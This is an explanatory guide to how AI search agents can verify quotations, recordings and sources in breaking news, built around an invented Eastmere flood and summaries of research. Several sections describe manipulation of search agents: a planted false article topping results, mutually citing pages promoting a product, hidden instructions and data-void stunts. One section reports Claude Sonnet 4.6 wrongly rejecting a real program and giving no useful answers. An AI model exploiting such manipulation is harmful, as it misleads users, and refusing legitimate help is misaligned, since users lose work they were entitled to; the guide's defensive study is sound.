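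**Translation.** Two good translators will choose different words, so an agent can check a quotation word for word only in the original language. When Gemini quoted a French radio sketch, Radio France could compare the French with its own transcript and see that Gemini had changed the tense and added "non, non". An agent that had only an English translation might have attributed the differences to the translator. Agents should search in the speaker's language, keep the original sentence in their notes, and tell the reader that the quotation is a translation and who translated it.

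**Cuts and context.** A quotation can mislead because its wording was changed or because it leaves out context. The European Parliament had said that EU membership criteria "are not up for negotiation". Perplexity kept the start of the sentence but changed the ending to say that Türkiye had not met the criteria. Even an accurate extract can mislead. Suppose the mayor of Eastmere had said, "We were told the wall would hold, and I didn't believe it." A quotation that stopped at the comma would suggest that he had believed it. The agent should read at least the paragraphs on either side of a quotation, and the question if the words are an answer.

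### When to drop the quotation marks

Readers expect words in quotation marks to be exact. If the agent has good evidence of what someone meant but not of the wording, such as when two reliable reports differ slightly or it has only a summary, it should paraphrase without quotation marks and name the speaker. It can also quote the few words that all the records share. A paraphrase must still be accurate. ChatGPT, for example, wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", when the article it cited suggested that he lacked preparation.

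Turning an invented quotation into a paraphrase does not make it accurate. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor and media executive, published invented quotations in 15 of 53 posts on his Substack newsletter, some of them from AI summaries he had trusted. He said afterwards that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted, the journalist who wrote CJR's article, objected that there was nothing to paraphrase because she hadn't said anything of the kind. An agent needs evidence that a person made a point before it chooses how to word it. The opposite error is to copy someone's sentence without quotation marks, which hides whose words they are.

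### Recordings of speech

A recording can be fake, cut or wrongly labelled, so it doesn't prove on its own who spoke or what they said. Grok told Full Fact that an AI-generated video of Keir Starmer responding to criticism of his government was real. Results from voice-clone detectors are weak evidence when a clip is compressed, so the agent should look mainly at the circumstances of the recording.

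Checking recorded speech begins with confirming that the event took place. Suppose an agent retrieves a 20-second clip of a man speaking at a lectern, and the uploader says he is the mayor of Eastmere. The council's website has a notice of a briefing by the mayor at 5:30 a.m. in the council chamber, and a local reporter posted from the room at 5:45, so the briefing took place. The crest behind the man matches pictures of the chamber. All this fits the uploader's claim, but the camera is too far away to show the man's face clearly, and a council engineer could have spoken at the same lectern.

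Next the agent looks for whoever published the clip first. The earliest copy it finds went up at 6:20 a.m., from an account with no earlier posts about Eastmere. The three web pages came later, the first at 7:05, and the man in the clip says the words they quote. All three may have taken the quotation from the clip, so the agent shouldn't count them as three independent sources.

A longer recording is the most useful thing to find, because it can show who introduced the speaker and what he said before the clip starts. This clip starts on the word "We". The mayor may have been speaking for the council, or he may equally have been quoting angry residents: "People keep telling me, 'We were told the wall would hold.'" The agent checks the council's video channel and the local broadcaster and finds no full recording yet.

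Finally, the agent needs the exact words, and an automatic transcript may get them wrong. "Would hold" and "wouldn't hold" sound alike in an echoing room, but the difference determines whether the mayor's advisers let him down or he ignored them. A developer can have the agent run two transcription tools on the key sentence and compare the results. If the results differ, the agent should tell the reader that the word is unclear and give its time in the clip.

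### What a denial proves

A speaker's denial is worth more when the speaker has little reason to lie. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that someone did or didn't say something, and that people deny words they never said 95% of the time. The denial multiplies the odds that the quotation is false by

P(denial | never said it) / P(denial | said it).

Suppose a quotation has a 50% chance of being false, and 95% of people would deny words they never said. If the words are harmless, perhaps 5% of people who really said them would also deny them. The ratio is then 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and a denial raises the chance that the quotation is false to 95%. If the words could end a career, perhaps 60% of people who said them would deny them. The ratio falls to about 1.6, and a denial raises the chance to only 61%. These invented percentages illustrate why the same denial from a press office can be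 almost conclusive in one case and nearly useless in another.

The quotations in the Vandermeersch case were easy to check. Euronews (2026) reports that seven of the people quoted confirmed they had never made the statements, and the quotations were also missing from the publications he had cited. Those seven people had little to gain from disowning unremarkable comments, but even honest speakers can forget what they said. The CJR writer searched for the words attributed to her before concluding that, as far as she could tell, she had never said them.

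The agent should check exactly what the speaker denies. A speaker who says "That was taken out of context" concedes having said the words, and one who says "I don't recall saying that" denies very little. A claim that the recording is fake is specific enough to test, and a full recording from someone else in the room would settle it. A confirmation is usually better evidence than a denial, particularly when the words are embarrassing, though a politician may accept credit for a good line they never said. The agent has to check that any denial or confirmation comes from the speaker's own office, since people can fake those too.

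A mayor's silence on the morning of a flood doesn't prove that a clip of him is real or fake. For now, the agent can write: "In a 20-second clip posted at 6:20 a.m., a man whom the uploader identifies as the mayor says, 'We were told the wall would hold.' The mayor gave a briefing that morning in what appears to be the same room. I found no full recording and no comment from his office."

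## Weighing sources that agree or disagree

The three websites that quote the mayor of Eastmere are good evidence of what he said if each had a reporter who heard him speak. If all three took the quote from the same clip, they provide no evidence beyond the clip itself.

Suppose an agent gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, and a report of it is four times likelier to appear if the claim is true than if it is false. A 20% chance means odds of 0.25 to 1, and each independent report multiplies the odds by 4:

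odds after n independent reports = 0.25 × 4ⁿ.

One report brings the odds to 1, or a probability of 50%. Two bring it to 80% and three to 94%. But if the second and third reports are copies of the first, they would have appeared whether or not the claim was true. Each then multiplies the odds by 1, so the probability stays at 50%.

Counting copies of a report as separate evidence causes a larger error when another source disagrees. Suppose an agent initially gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, or odds of 0.25. Three websites then carry the same report, which is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true, and an independent source issues a denial that is four times as likely if the claim is false. If the agent counts each website, it gets odds of 0.25 × 4³ / 4 = 4, or 80%, whereas if it counts the report once, it gets 0.25 × 4 / 4 = 0.25 and stays at 20%.

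Sources can be independent for one claim and not for another. Ten reporters at the mayor's briefing are ten sources for what he said. If he told them that engineers had approved the wall, they count as only one source for the approval, because all ten got it from him.

### Reports that share part of their origin

Many reports are only partly independent. Two reporters might interview different residents but rely on the same press officer. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much evidence such reports provide. In their model, a source answers a yes-or-no question, and three reports repeat the source's answer with occasional errors. Each report is right 65% of the time.

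Three agreeing reports are worth less when their errors are correlated, and even a modest shared origin removes much of the value of their agreement. They are worth three independent reports with no correlation, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and one if they are copies. In the example above, each report is right 80% of the time. Under the same model, three agreeing reports raise the probability from 20% to 94% with no correlation, 70% at 0.3, 58% at 0.6 and 50% if they are copies.

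For numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, there is a simple formula. If the correlation between any two estimates is ρ, then k estimates are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, three estimates of the flood's depth are worth 1.5, and even a thousand are worth less than two.

An agent can't measure these correlations from a few web pages, so a developer may tell it to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested that instruction on four models. When the reports' errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly in all 744 cases, and their probabilities became less accurate because they ignored useful reports. The instruction hurt Claude Haiku 5.5 when the errors were independent and helped it when the reports were copies. Counting each source once is still a sensible default on the morning after a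 flood, when websites are quickly copying each other, but an agent should drop it when it can see that reporters worked separately.

### Finding a common origin

Copying is common in ordinary news. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample covered only about 28% of the full collection and so left out many of the matching articles.

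They also labelled 150 matched pairs by type. In 52 pairs, both outlets had run the same news agency story. Another 40 pairs came from outlets with the same owner, 22 from other licensed content and eight from press releases. One was a republished article. The remaining 27 were false matches, where different stories shared text such as a login notice. Software should therefore remove menus and notices before comparing pages.

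An agent can check for a common origin like this:

1. **Follow the attribution.** Find out where each page got the claim. "According to a video circulating online" leads back to the video.
2. **Look for a shared supplier.** Check for an agency credit, a common owner or a press release with the same phrases.
3. **Compare wording and mistakes.** If two pages misspell an engineer's name in the same way, one probably copied the other or both used the same text.
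4. **Look for new information.** A reporter who did separate work will usually have a detail, name or quotation that the earlier report lacks.
5. **Count doubtful cases together.** If the agent can't tell whether two reports are independent, it should not count them as two confirmations.

The fourth check is useful because AI can now reword an article in seconds. Metales and colleagues' text-matching software linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that three AI models had rewritten. A test that counted new names in the later article separated AI rewrites from independent reports almost perfectly. However, it identified only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on an earlier report, so a new name doesn't prove that an article is independent.

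In the Eastmere example, suppose the second website links to the first, the third embeds the clip, and none of the three adds any detail to what is in the clip. The agent should treat all three as one source, the clip. If a radio reporter who was in the room then publishes her own notes with the same words, those notes are a second source for the quotation.

Agreement from other AI models isn't independent confirmation either. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a test in which three models from different companies answered from retrieved text that was entirely false. Their agreement was 0.96 on a scale where 1 is complete, and they were wrong 99% of the time. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about agents that share a model family, a document collection or a tool. A developer who wants a second opinion from another agent should have it search for evidence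 itself, preferably without seeing the first agent's conclusion.

### Models that count copies as confirmation

Metales and colleagues tested whether models notice copying by giving them 80 false claims about invented people. The models had no way to know the truth except through the reports in the prompt. This table shows how often they accepted the false claims:

| Model | One report | Three copies from different outlets | Three copies with a note that they are one source |
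| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two small models treated copies as confirmation and mostly ignored the note. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any claim after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the note well, but when it didn't have the note and the three reports were worded differently, it accepted every false claim. Different wording doesn't establish that anyone gathered the information separately.

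All four models are well behind those of late 2026, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current agents. A developer can avoid depending on the model's judgement by removing copies before the model reads them. In a larger test with real articles, showing phi4 only one report from each group of copies cut the share of false claims it accepted from around 60% to 9%. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. The method worked less well against rewrites with invented details, where phi4 still accepted 34% of the false claims, and it can't help when several sources coordinate on a lie without copying each other.

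### Rating the source and the information separately

Intelligence services deal with repeated reports by grading each one twice, under a system called the Admiralty code. A letter rates the source and a number rates the information. Dragos, in *STANAG 2511*, reproduces the definitions in a NATO standard from 2003, which this table condenses:

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
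| A | Dependable every time | 1 | Backed by a separate source |
| B | Dependable in most cases | 2 | Likely to be true |
| C | Dependable to some degree | 3 | Could be true |
| D | More often wrong than right | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Has proved untrustworthy | 5 | Unlikely to be true |
| F | No record to judge by | 6 | No basis for a judgement |

Under NATO's doctrine, analysts should grade the reliability of a source and the credibility of its information independently, so that a high grade for one doesn't raise the other. A report from a usually reliable source gets B2 if it is probably true and B6 if nobody can judge whether it is true. Analysts should also consider whether the source had access to the information. This is useful for agents to consider too, since a respected national newspaper may know no more than an anonymous resident about what happened at one hospital entrance.

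The 2003 standard reserves grade 1 for information that certainly comes from a different source than the existing reports. If independence is uncertain, the best available grade is 2, however many reports there are. This rule prevents the mistake of counting websites instead of independent sources. NATO's doctrine also warns of "circular reporting", where several units retransmit one source's report until it looks like several reports.

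An agent should be careful not to treat F and 6 as the worst ratings. They come last in the table, but they mean "unknown". Software that converted the letters to scores from 6 down to 1 would rank an unfamiliar eyewitness below a proven liar. The account that posted the Eastmere clip has no record the agent can judge, so it gets F. The clip fits what the agent knows about the briefing but lacks confirmation, so the quotation gets 3.

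The code is less reliable for breaking news because its middle grades depend on how well a report fits past behaviour. If the Eastmere wall had held for a century, the first report of its collapse would look "doubtful" because the event was unusual. An agent that uses the code should treat a 4 or a 5 as a reason to check further.

### Which sources assistants cite

Website ratings correspond to the letter in the Admiralty code, since they rate the publisher, not the particular claim. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, used such ratings to assess the sources that chat assistants cite. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 fact-checked claims about health, climate change, US politics, the war in Ukraine and local subjects.

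| Assistant | Citations to credible sources | Citations to non-credible sources | Conversations with a disinformation site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% |

The first two columns leave out unrated sites, and the remaining citations went to sources with intermediate ratings. Non-credible sources were a small share, but ChatGPT cited so many pages per conversation that about one conversation in seven included a disinformation site. The non-credible share was highest for GPT-4o on the war in Ukraine, at 4.6% of citations. GPT-4o's non-credible share also rose from 1.8% to 2.7% when the user seemed to believe the claim, though the study is too small to be sure of that difference.

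When GPT-5 used its thinking mode, 86% of its citations went to credible sources, compared with 70% otherwise. GPT-5 switched to thinking mode automatically, and in only about a tenth of conversations, so differences in the questions may explain some of the improvement.

An assistant can also repeat a bad source accurately. When Qwen Chat cited at least one non-credible source, such sources supported about 60% of the factual statements in its answer. A test of whether citations support an answer would have passed those statements.

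These assistants date from the second half of 2025. The test was easier than a breaking story in one respect, because fact checks of the claims already existed. About 89% of the GPT-4o and GPT-5 conversations cited at least one fact-checking site.

### A false article at the top of the results

When sources seem to contradict each other, the agent should first check whether they describe the same thing. "Two missing" at 6 a.m. and "five missing" at 9 a.m. can both be true, as can "the hospital flooded" and "the wards stayed dry". If a real conflict remains, the agent has to look at where each claim came from.

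Shah and Ozgur (2026) test this with the *Synthetic Web* benchmark. They used GPT-5 to create four invented worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. They asked 587 questions, running each one ten times with ordinary search results, then ten more times with a single false article, written for that question, at the top of the first results page. The true articles remained available, and they instructed the models in the prompt to be sceptical and compare sources.

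| Model | Correct with ordinary results | Correct with one false article on top |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

One question was about the maximum penalty under a fictional law. At least four independent articles gave it as $2.5 million. A false article gave it as $8.7 million, cited a study that didn't exist and called the true figure a common mistake. GPT-4o ran one search, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. In some runs, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including true ones, and still gave the false figure.

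The models hardly searched more when the results conflicted. GPT-5 made an average of 6.45 tool calls per question with ordinary results and 6.61 with the false article. The models' stated confidence stayed high even as their accuracy fell sharply, so a developer could not have used it to decide which answers needed another check. More searching wouldn't always have helped. GPT-5 made 162 calls on one timeline question and still got the order of events wrong.

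People using the same search tool did far better, scoring 98% on ordinary results and 93% with the false article. The questions were therefore answerable, but the comparison is rough. It used only 50 questions from one world, and each person answered the same questions in both conditions, so some may have remembered an answer from the version without the false article.

The benchmark is also limited by its six models, which all come from OpenAI and are now old. One of them, o4-mini, got almost nothing right even without a false article, which suggests that the set-up caused some failures unrelated to judging sources. Shah and Ozgur didn't try placing the false article lower in the results, so we can't tell how much its position mattered. But the drop in GPT-5's score is too large for these problems to explain, since the false article was the only planned difference between the two conditions.

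### Apparent authority and apparent agreement

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes *SearchGEO*, a June 2026 test that covers newer models from several companies. The test gave 13 models 308 cases each: 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, each in one clean version and six manipulated versions. The manipulated results promoted a particular product or service, and the test counted a false endorsement when the agent recommended it.

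The rate of false endorsement ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini had 0.8%, Grok 4.3 had 7.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 21.2%. The rates also depended heavily on which cue the manipulation exploited:

| Cue | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions hidden from human readers | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Factual claims hidden from human readers | 2.4% | 18.2% |
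| A search summary that doesn't match its page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One source that looks official | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Several sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Sources that cite one another | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Models have become good at ignoring hidden orders. They are much worse at recognising false evidence, which contains no order to refuse.

Chen and colleagues varied the number of sources for Gemini 3 Flash, the model most easily misled. It endorsed the product in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two that looked different and appeared to agree, and 77% with three. Repeating the same source or moving the false results up or down the page made almost no difference.

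This is compatible with Metales and colleagues' finding that copies persuade models, because their copies came from differently named outlets. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims, compared with 71% when the outlets differed. Both findings fit a model that counts names instead of origins, although phi4 also responded to repetition alone.

Even when the agent didn't endorse the promoted product, sources that cited one another moved its answer noticeably towards that product in 15% of cases. Self-review is a poor safeguard against such manipulation. In the consumer technology cases, models rated the credibility of their own manipulated answers at 0.61 out of 1, while an outside model rated the same answers at 0.30.

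A prompt that told agents to examine and cross-check sources reduced false endorsements for all three models tested, from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Such a prompt is worth including, but reducing false endorsements much further may require training in source evaluation.

The low rates warrant some caution because GPT-5.4-mini rarely looked beyond the first results, which suggests that it relied mainly on what it already knew. That works for a question about an established type of product, but not for one about last night's flood. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results are more encouraging because it often identified the false pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the other pages.

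(GPT-5.4-mini also wrote the false pages and judged the answers. A check of some judgements by a Claude model found complete agreement, so this probably didn't distort the ranking much.)

### Rejecting something real

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite fault in a smaller test. Chen and colleagues asked for help choosing add-ons for OpenClaw, a real program for running AI agents, and gave the models genuine search results. In eight of ten cases Claude denied that OpenClaw or its add-on system was legitimate, and it gave no useful answer in any of the ten. GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten well.

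The results reversed when three false sources promoted an add-on that didn't exist. Claude rejected the add-on every time, while GPT-5.4-mini accepted it every time and gave the command to install it. A developer would choose Claude if they looked only at false endorsements, but GPT-5.4-mini if they looked only at useful answers to clean questions.

Claude seems to have reacted partly to how risky the tasks were. In four of the scenarios, Chen and colleagues replaced risky tasks with read-only ones, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight. Claude then stopped denying that the product was real, but still gave no useful answer in three of the four. In a few tests with other software, it didn't reject anything real, so the problem may be largely specific to OpenClaw. Ten cases are too few to show how common such rejections are, but they show that a model with a 0% endorsement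 rate can still serve users badly by rejecting real products.

For a briefing, the equivalent fault would be to call the hospital photo fake because an unknown account posted it.

### When there is only one page

Sometimes the agent finds no disagreement because only one page discusses the subject. Lily Ray, a search engine specialist, describes testing this in *The AI Slop Loop*. In January 2026, she published an AI-written article on her blog about a Google search update that never happened. The article said Google had approved the update "between slices of leftover pizza".

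Within 24 hours, Google's AI Overviews presented the update as real and repeated the pizza story, even though Ray's blog was the only source. ChatGPT repeated it too, but included a caveat that the announcement didn't match Google's official communications. That gave the user a useful, specific reason for doubt, because Google would normally announce its own update.

Ray's blog is well known in her field, which might have helped. But Thomas Germain, a BBC journalist, got a similar result from his little-visited personal site, where he ranked himself as the best technology journalist at eating hot dogs. Google's AI tools and ChatGPT repeated the claim within a day, while Claude did not. Scientific American interviewed him about the experiment in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*.

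Google replied that hardly anyone would search for such a thing, and that poor results can occur in "data voids", where the web has little information. That is a fair reason not to judge ordinary searches by two stunts. But it is less reassuring for news, because the web has little information about any sudden local event at first. For the first hour after the Eastmere wall gave way, one mistaken post could have been the only page about it.

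Copies of a single false story can also fill a void. In 2025, Ray asked Perplexity for news about the search industry, and it reported a "Perspectives" update that had never happened. It cited two AI-generated blog posts. She found the same story on several other sites, which had apparently copied it from one another, and chatbots were still repeating it months later.

Deliberate campaigns can also make a claim look widely supported. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website for a fake American think tank that published a hundred unsigned "reports" in nine days. According to the researcher Nick Cleveland-Stout, an advertising firm created the site and received nearly a million dollars from the Israeli government through subcontracts. The hundred reports count as one source with an undisclosed interest.

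If the agent finds only one origin for a claim, it should ask who else would know. For example, a hospital notice, an ambulance service update or a local traffic report would probably mention a closed hospital entrance. If none of them does, that is weak evidence against the claim after 20 minutes, but considerably stronger evidence after a day.

### Accurate pictures that suggest something false

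An agent can check every item separately and still end up with a false account. *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two photos, one of residents waiting and another of a rescue boat leaving. Both are real and accurately captioned, but together they suggest that rescuers abandoned the residents, because neither shows the evacuation that took place in between.

The researchers built 544 cases like this from 61 videos. An AI system selected authentic frames and wrote accurate captions, and the frames appeared as posts from several accounts. Twelve models then judged a false claim that the posts suggested. On average, the six commercial models accepted the claim 62% of the time, and the six models with downloadable weights accepted it 69% of the time. GPT-6 Sol accepted 62% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted 64%, so recent models have this problem too.

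On average, the models accepted the claims less than 10% of the time when they saw frames sampled from the whole video, in order or shuffled, and less than 2% of the time when they saw only the claim. The selection of frames therefore caused most of the errors. Emergency response had the highest acceptance rate of the eight subjects, at 73%.

Confidence was again a poor warning of error, averaging 0.83 out of 1 when the commercial models accepted false claims and 0.89 when the others did. Asking a model five times and taking the majority answer changed little. Review by another model helped more, but between 35% and 77% of the false claims still passed, depending on the models. The reviewer saw the same selected posts, so it had no information about the omitted events either.

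The models in this test could not search for the original video. An agent with search tools might do much better, but Hu and colleagues didn't test one. The test also used posts designed to mislead, so the acceptance rates don't apply to ordinary collections of photos.

Suppose the Eastmere agent finds a second photo, of ambulances leaving the hospital that morning. Together with the photo of the flooded entrance, it suggests an evacuation. But the ambulances may have been answering ordinary calls, and neither photo shows a patient being moved. Before the agent writes that the hospital was evacuated, it needs a source for the evacuation itself, such as the hospital, the ambulance service or someone who was moved.

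## Deciding whether to state, attribute or leave out, and how to word doubt

An agent often finishes its checks without knowing whether an item is real. It can then state what the item seems to show, attribute the claim and add a caveat, check further, or leave the item out. The best choice depends on how likely the item is to be false and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Comparing the costs

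Suppose stating a false item does 100 units of harm and stating a true one does none. Attributing a false item does 30 units, because some readers will believe it despite the caveat. Attributing a true item does 5, because the caveat takes up space and may discourage readers from relying on it. Leaving out a true item does 20, and leaving out a false one does none. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

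If *p* is the chance that the item is false, the expected costs are

- state: 100*p*
- attribute: 30*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 + 25*p*
- leave out: 20(1 − *p*)

If *p* is the probability that the item is false, the expected loss is 100*p* for stating it, 5 + 25*p* for attributing it and 20(1 − *p*) for leaving it out. Stating has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 5/75, or 6.7%, and attributing has the lowest from there up to 15/45, or 33%. Above that, the agent should leave the item out.

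| Chance that the item is false | State | Attribute | Leave out | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3% | 3 | 5.75 | 19.4 | State |
| 10% | 10 | 7.5 | 18 | Attribute |
| 25% | 25 | 11.25 | 15 | Attribute |
| 50% | 50 | 17.5 | 10 | Leave out |
| 80% | 80 | 25 | 4 | Leave out |

An agent rarely knows *p* precisely, and models' stated confidence has been a poor guide to their errors. But the agent only has to place each item in one of three bands, and it can usually do that from the evidence. An item belongs in the first band if the agent has confirmed both its source and its content. The Eastmere photo probably belongs in the second, with *p* at roughly 25%, because its location matches but its date and photographer are unknown.

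### When another check pays

Suppose one more check would settle whether the item is true, and its time and delay count as a loss of 3. The agent could then state a true item or drop a false one with no further loss, so checking is worthwhile whenever every other option has an expected loss above 3. That is the case when the chance that the item is false is between 3% and 85%.

Few checks are this conclusive. Suppose instead that the check confirms 60% of true items and wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. Of 400 items like the Eastmere photo, 300 are true and 100 are false, so the check confirms 180 true items and five false ones. The agent states all 185, and the five errors produce a loss of 500. It leaves out the other 215 because 44% of them are false. That omits 120 true items, for a loss of 2,400. The average loss is 7.25 per item, or 10.25 including the check itself. Attributing the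 items without checking would have meant an average loss of 11.25, so the check is just worth making.

The range in which the same check is worth running shrinks to between 21% and 57%. Outside that range, the result wouldn't improve the agent's decision enough to justify running it.

### How the stakes move the thresholds

Write *S* for the cost of stating a falsehood, *F* and *T* for the cost of attributing a false or a true item, and *O* for the cost of omitting a true one. The agent should state an item if the chance that it is false is below

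*T* / (*T* + *S* − *F*)

and leave it out if the chance is above

(*O* − *T*) / (*O* − *T* + *F*).

If the item accuses someone of a crime, a mistake does far more damage. Raising *S* to 1,000 and *F* to 300 lowers the two thresholds to 0.7% and 4.8%, so the agent should leave out an accusation that has even a one-in-twenty chance of being false.

Now suppose the item is a report that a bridge on the user's route has collapsed, and the harm of leaving out a true report is rated 200 instead of 20. The agent should leave the report out only if the chance that it's false is above 87%, up from 33%. It should still state the report as fact only if that chance is below 6.7%. Urgency is a good reason to pass on a doubtful warning with a caveat, but not to state it as fact.

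Multiplying every other loss by ten while the loss from checking stays at 3 leaves both thresholds unchanged but makes checking more worthwhile. A check that settles the matter is now worthwhile at any probability from 0.3% to 98.5%.

The thresholds also depend on how much harm the caveat prevents. If *F* rises from 30 to 75, the two thresholds meet at 16.7% and attribution is never the best choice. With these values, attributing an item makes sense only if the caveat prevents more than a quarter of the harm that a flat statement would do.

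### What newsrooms publish

The Tow Center's *Amateur Footage*, a study of how news organisations use pictures and videos from the public, found that almost all of them refused to publish material unless they believed it was accurate. One journalist said his newsroom made an exception when it thought the public had a strong interest in seeing certain images. It published a written report with a link to the unverified footage and a disclaimer, then updated the report as the results of its checks came in.

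A producer interviewed for the study defended labelled footage of barrel bombs in Syria. Other sources had established that such bombings were happening all over the country, so the producer cared more about showing what they looked like than about an uncertain date or location. This argument supports using the footage to show that such bombings happened, but not as evidence of a particular bombing. A viewer learns something true about the war, but may also come to believe that a bomb fell on a named street on a named day. An agent could use such a clip to illustrate the pattern, provided it didn't give the clip a date.

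The Online News Association's ethics guide *User-generated content* accepts three approaches: verifying everything before use, relying on other organisations' checks, or quickly publishing anything plausible while being open about what remains unverified. It warns that the third approach risks misinforming readers. Newsrooms often take the second approach with material from news agencies. The Tow Center found that most newsrooms ran no checks of their own on agency footage, although some public broadcasters in Europe did. An AI agent can also rely on a news agency's checks if it names the agency that did them.

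Under the BBC's Editorial Guidelines, revised in 2025, staff should generally attribute claims they can't corroborate. In its *Accuracy* standard, the American public broadcaster PBS asks producers to have at least two authoritative, independent sources before they include breaking news or controversial claims. PBS also asks them to be open about where outside material came from, how and how far they verified it, and why they included it.

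The *New York Times* used a label in early 2026 when it published a photo that Donald Trump had posted, which appeared to show Venezuela's captured leader, Nicolás Maduro, handcuffed aboard a US warship. Trusting News' *In AI age, explain how you verify visuals* describes how the paper's director of photography told readers that her team could not fully verify the photo, and why they had judged it newsworthy anyway. Attribution worked well here because it was news that the president had posted the photo. Even if the photo had turned out to be fake, the report that he posted it would still have been true and important. Attributing the Eastmere photo gives the reader much less, because it is not similarly newsworthy that an anonymous account posted a picture of a hospital.

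An agent writing for one user has more reason than a broadcaster to include material labelled as unverified, because the user can ask follow-up questions and may need a doubtful report before anyone can confirm it. The stricter newsroom policy is still the better model for claims that could harm someone, because a caveat does little to undo the harm.

### The Lil Tay hoax

In August 2023, a post on the Instagram account of Lil Tay, a teenage rapper from Canada, announced that she had died. Several news organisations reported the death and attributed it to the post. A day later she turned out to be alive and blamed a third party for the hoax.

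The BBC didn't report the death, so it had no coverage to correct. Its reporter Daniel Rosney explained why in the Reuters Institute's *How the BBC fact-checks celebrity deaths (and other prominent news stories)*. He noticed that the post was the only source for the other reports. He emailed the contact address on the account to ask for someone to speak to by phone, but got no confirmation. A database of celebrities' managers had no entry for her. Police in Canada and the United States, where she had connections, knew of no matching death. After ten hours he still had no confirmation, and BBC News requires two sources. The newsroom also briefly considered a story about the "mystery" around her death but decided against it.

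The attribution in the other reports was accurate, since the post did exist, but it failed because readers had good reason to treat a statement on someone's own account as confirmation. Readers could tell from the words "according to her Instagram account" where the claim came from, but not that nobody had spoken to her family or that the account had been inactive. The number of outlets reporting the story then made it look well supported.

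Comparing the harms leads to the BBC's answer even on generous assumptions. Falsely reporting a living child's death is terrible, so set the harm of stating it at 1,000. A headline with an attribution does most of the same harm, so set that at 600. Few readers needed to know that day, so the harm of omission is still 20. The agent should then leave the claim out if it has more than a 2.4% chance of being false. Rosney conceded that things posted on social media accounts are often true. But even if 95% of such posts were true, the 5% chance of error would be above that threshold, and the agent should still leave the claim out.

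Leaving the claim out is harder to justify when a user asks an agent directly whether she has died. The agent could answer: "I can't confirm it. The only source I found is a post on her Instagram account. Every news report I read relies on that post, and I found no statement from her family, her management or the police." This answer mentions the claim, but it first says that the claim is unconfirmed, and it explains why the news reports add no independent evidence.

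### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, tells them to express uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. The need is greater when the model is less sure or a mistake would be more serious. This fits the cost comparison well, as does OpenAI's ranking of outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

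In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks why one company wants to buy another. OpenAI says the model should attribute the reason to reports and add that neither company has confirmed it. It would be a violation to state the reason as fact or to dismiss the whole subject as speculation.

OpenAI is much stricter about instructions in retrieved material than about claims in it. Models must treat any instruction in a web page or other tool output as information rather than an order, unless someone with authority has told them to follow it. No user or developer can override that rule, because it belongs to the highest of OpenAI's levels of authority. The advice on expressing uncertainty belongs to the lowest level, so context alone can override it. A model might take a request for "a short, confident briefing" as permission to drop its caveats. Developers can prevent this by explicitly telling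 the model to keep them, since their instruction outranks the default.

The difference may also help explain why search agents in tests have become good at ignoring hidden instructions but are still easily misled by false evidence. A model can follow the strict rule against obeying such instructions and still repeat a wrong caption.

OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec*. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The first change is relevant to questions like "When did the wall behind the hospital give way?", and the second to an agent that can't open an image. OpenAI calls the document its formal framework for model behaviour in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), but admits in the October 2025 version that its production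 models do not yet fully follow it.

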